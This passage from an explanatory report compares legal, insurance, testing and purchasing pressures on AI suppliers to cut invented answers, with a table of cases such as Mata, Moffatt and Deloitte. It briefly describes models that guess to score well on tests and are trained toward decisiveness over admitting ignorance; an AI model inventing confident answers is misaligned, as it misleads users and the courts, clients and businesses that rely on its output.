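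Evidence that sales follow test results is much weaker. Gemini gained users quickly even though its standard model had a high hallucination rate. Tests that reward guessing can also encourage suppliers to build models that guess.

Business buyers can avoid these problems by testing models on their own work. Bailey Klinger, whose company provides AI coaching, found that new models from the leading suppliers were starting to do worse in its internal tests unless the company adapted the software around them, which it did. Klinger (2026) blamed suppliers for training models mainly for programming and agents, which "pay the bills" and reward decisiveness rather than humility about what a model doesn't know. This is one small firm's account, but it illustrates a limit of buyers' trials. A trial helps a customer choose the best model on offer, but the largest customers have the most influence on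 what suppliers build.

### Comparing the pressures

| Pressure | Trigger | Who bears the cost | Speed | Evidence of an effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Court sanctions | A judge or opponent finds invented material | The lawyer, firm or litigant | Under four months in *Mata* | Cases rose for years after *Mata*; the fall in 2026 probably owes more to better models |
| Customers' claims | A customer loses money on a false answer | The company using the chatbot | 15 months in *Moffatt* | Air Canada noted the error so that it could update its chatbot; wider effect unclear |
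| Refunds | A client learns of invented material | The contractor | A few months for Deloitte | Deloitte corrected its report; KPMG later had the same problem |
| Defamation suits | A false answer harms a person or company | The supplier, if it loses or settles | Months for an injunction, often years for damages | Blocks on particular answers; little sign of general improvement |
| Insurance exclusions | A company buys or renews a policy | The company using the chatbot | Usually within a year | Unclear |
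| Cover priced on performance | Measured accuracy falls | The insurer, then its customers through premiums | Depends on how often the insurer tests | Too new to tell |
| Published tests | A tester publishes results | The supplier, through lost sales | Weeks to months | Legal vendors changed their advertising; effect on sales unclear |
| Buyers' own trials | A business considers a new model | The supplier that loses the contract | Before the purchase | Buyers adapt or choose another model; effect on suppliers hard to observe |

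Courts probably contributed little to the accuracy gains of 2026. Nearly all the penalties had fallen on users, and the most important ruling against a supplier came only in May of that year, concerned search summaries in one country and was open to appeal. Tests and business customers are more plausible causes because they affect a supplier's sales directly, and a widely followed test that penalizes wrong answers appeared shortly before the gains. But suppliers have rarely explained why they reduced errors. Fewer errors also make a model better at programming and other work that customers pay for, so a supplier could have made much of the same progress without considering its reputation for truthfulness.
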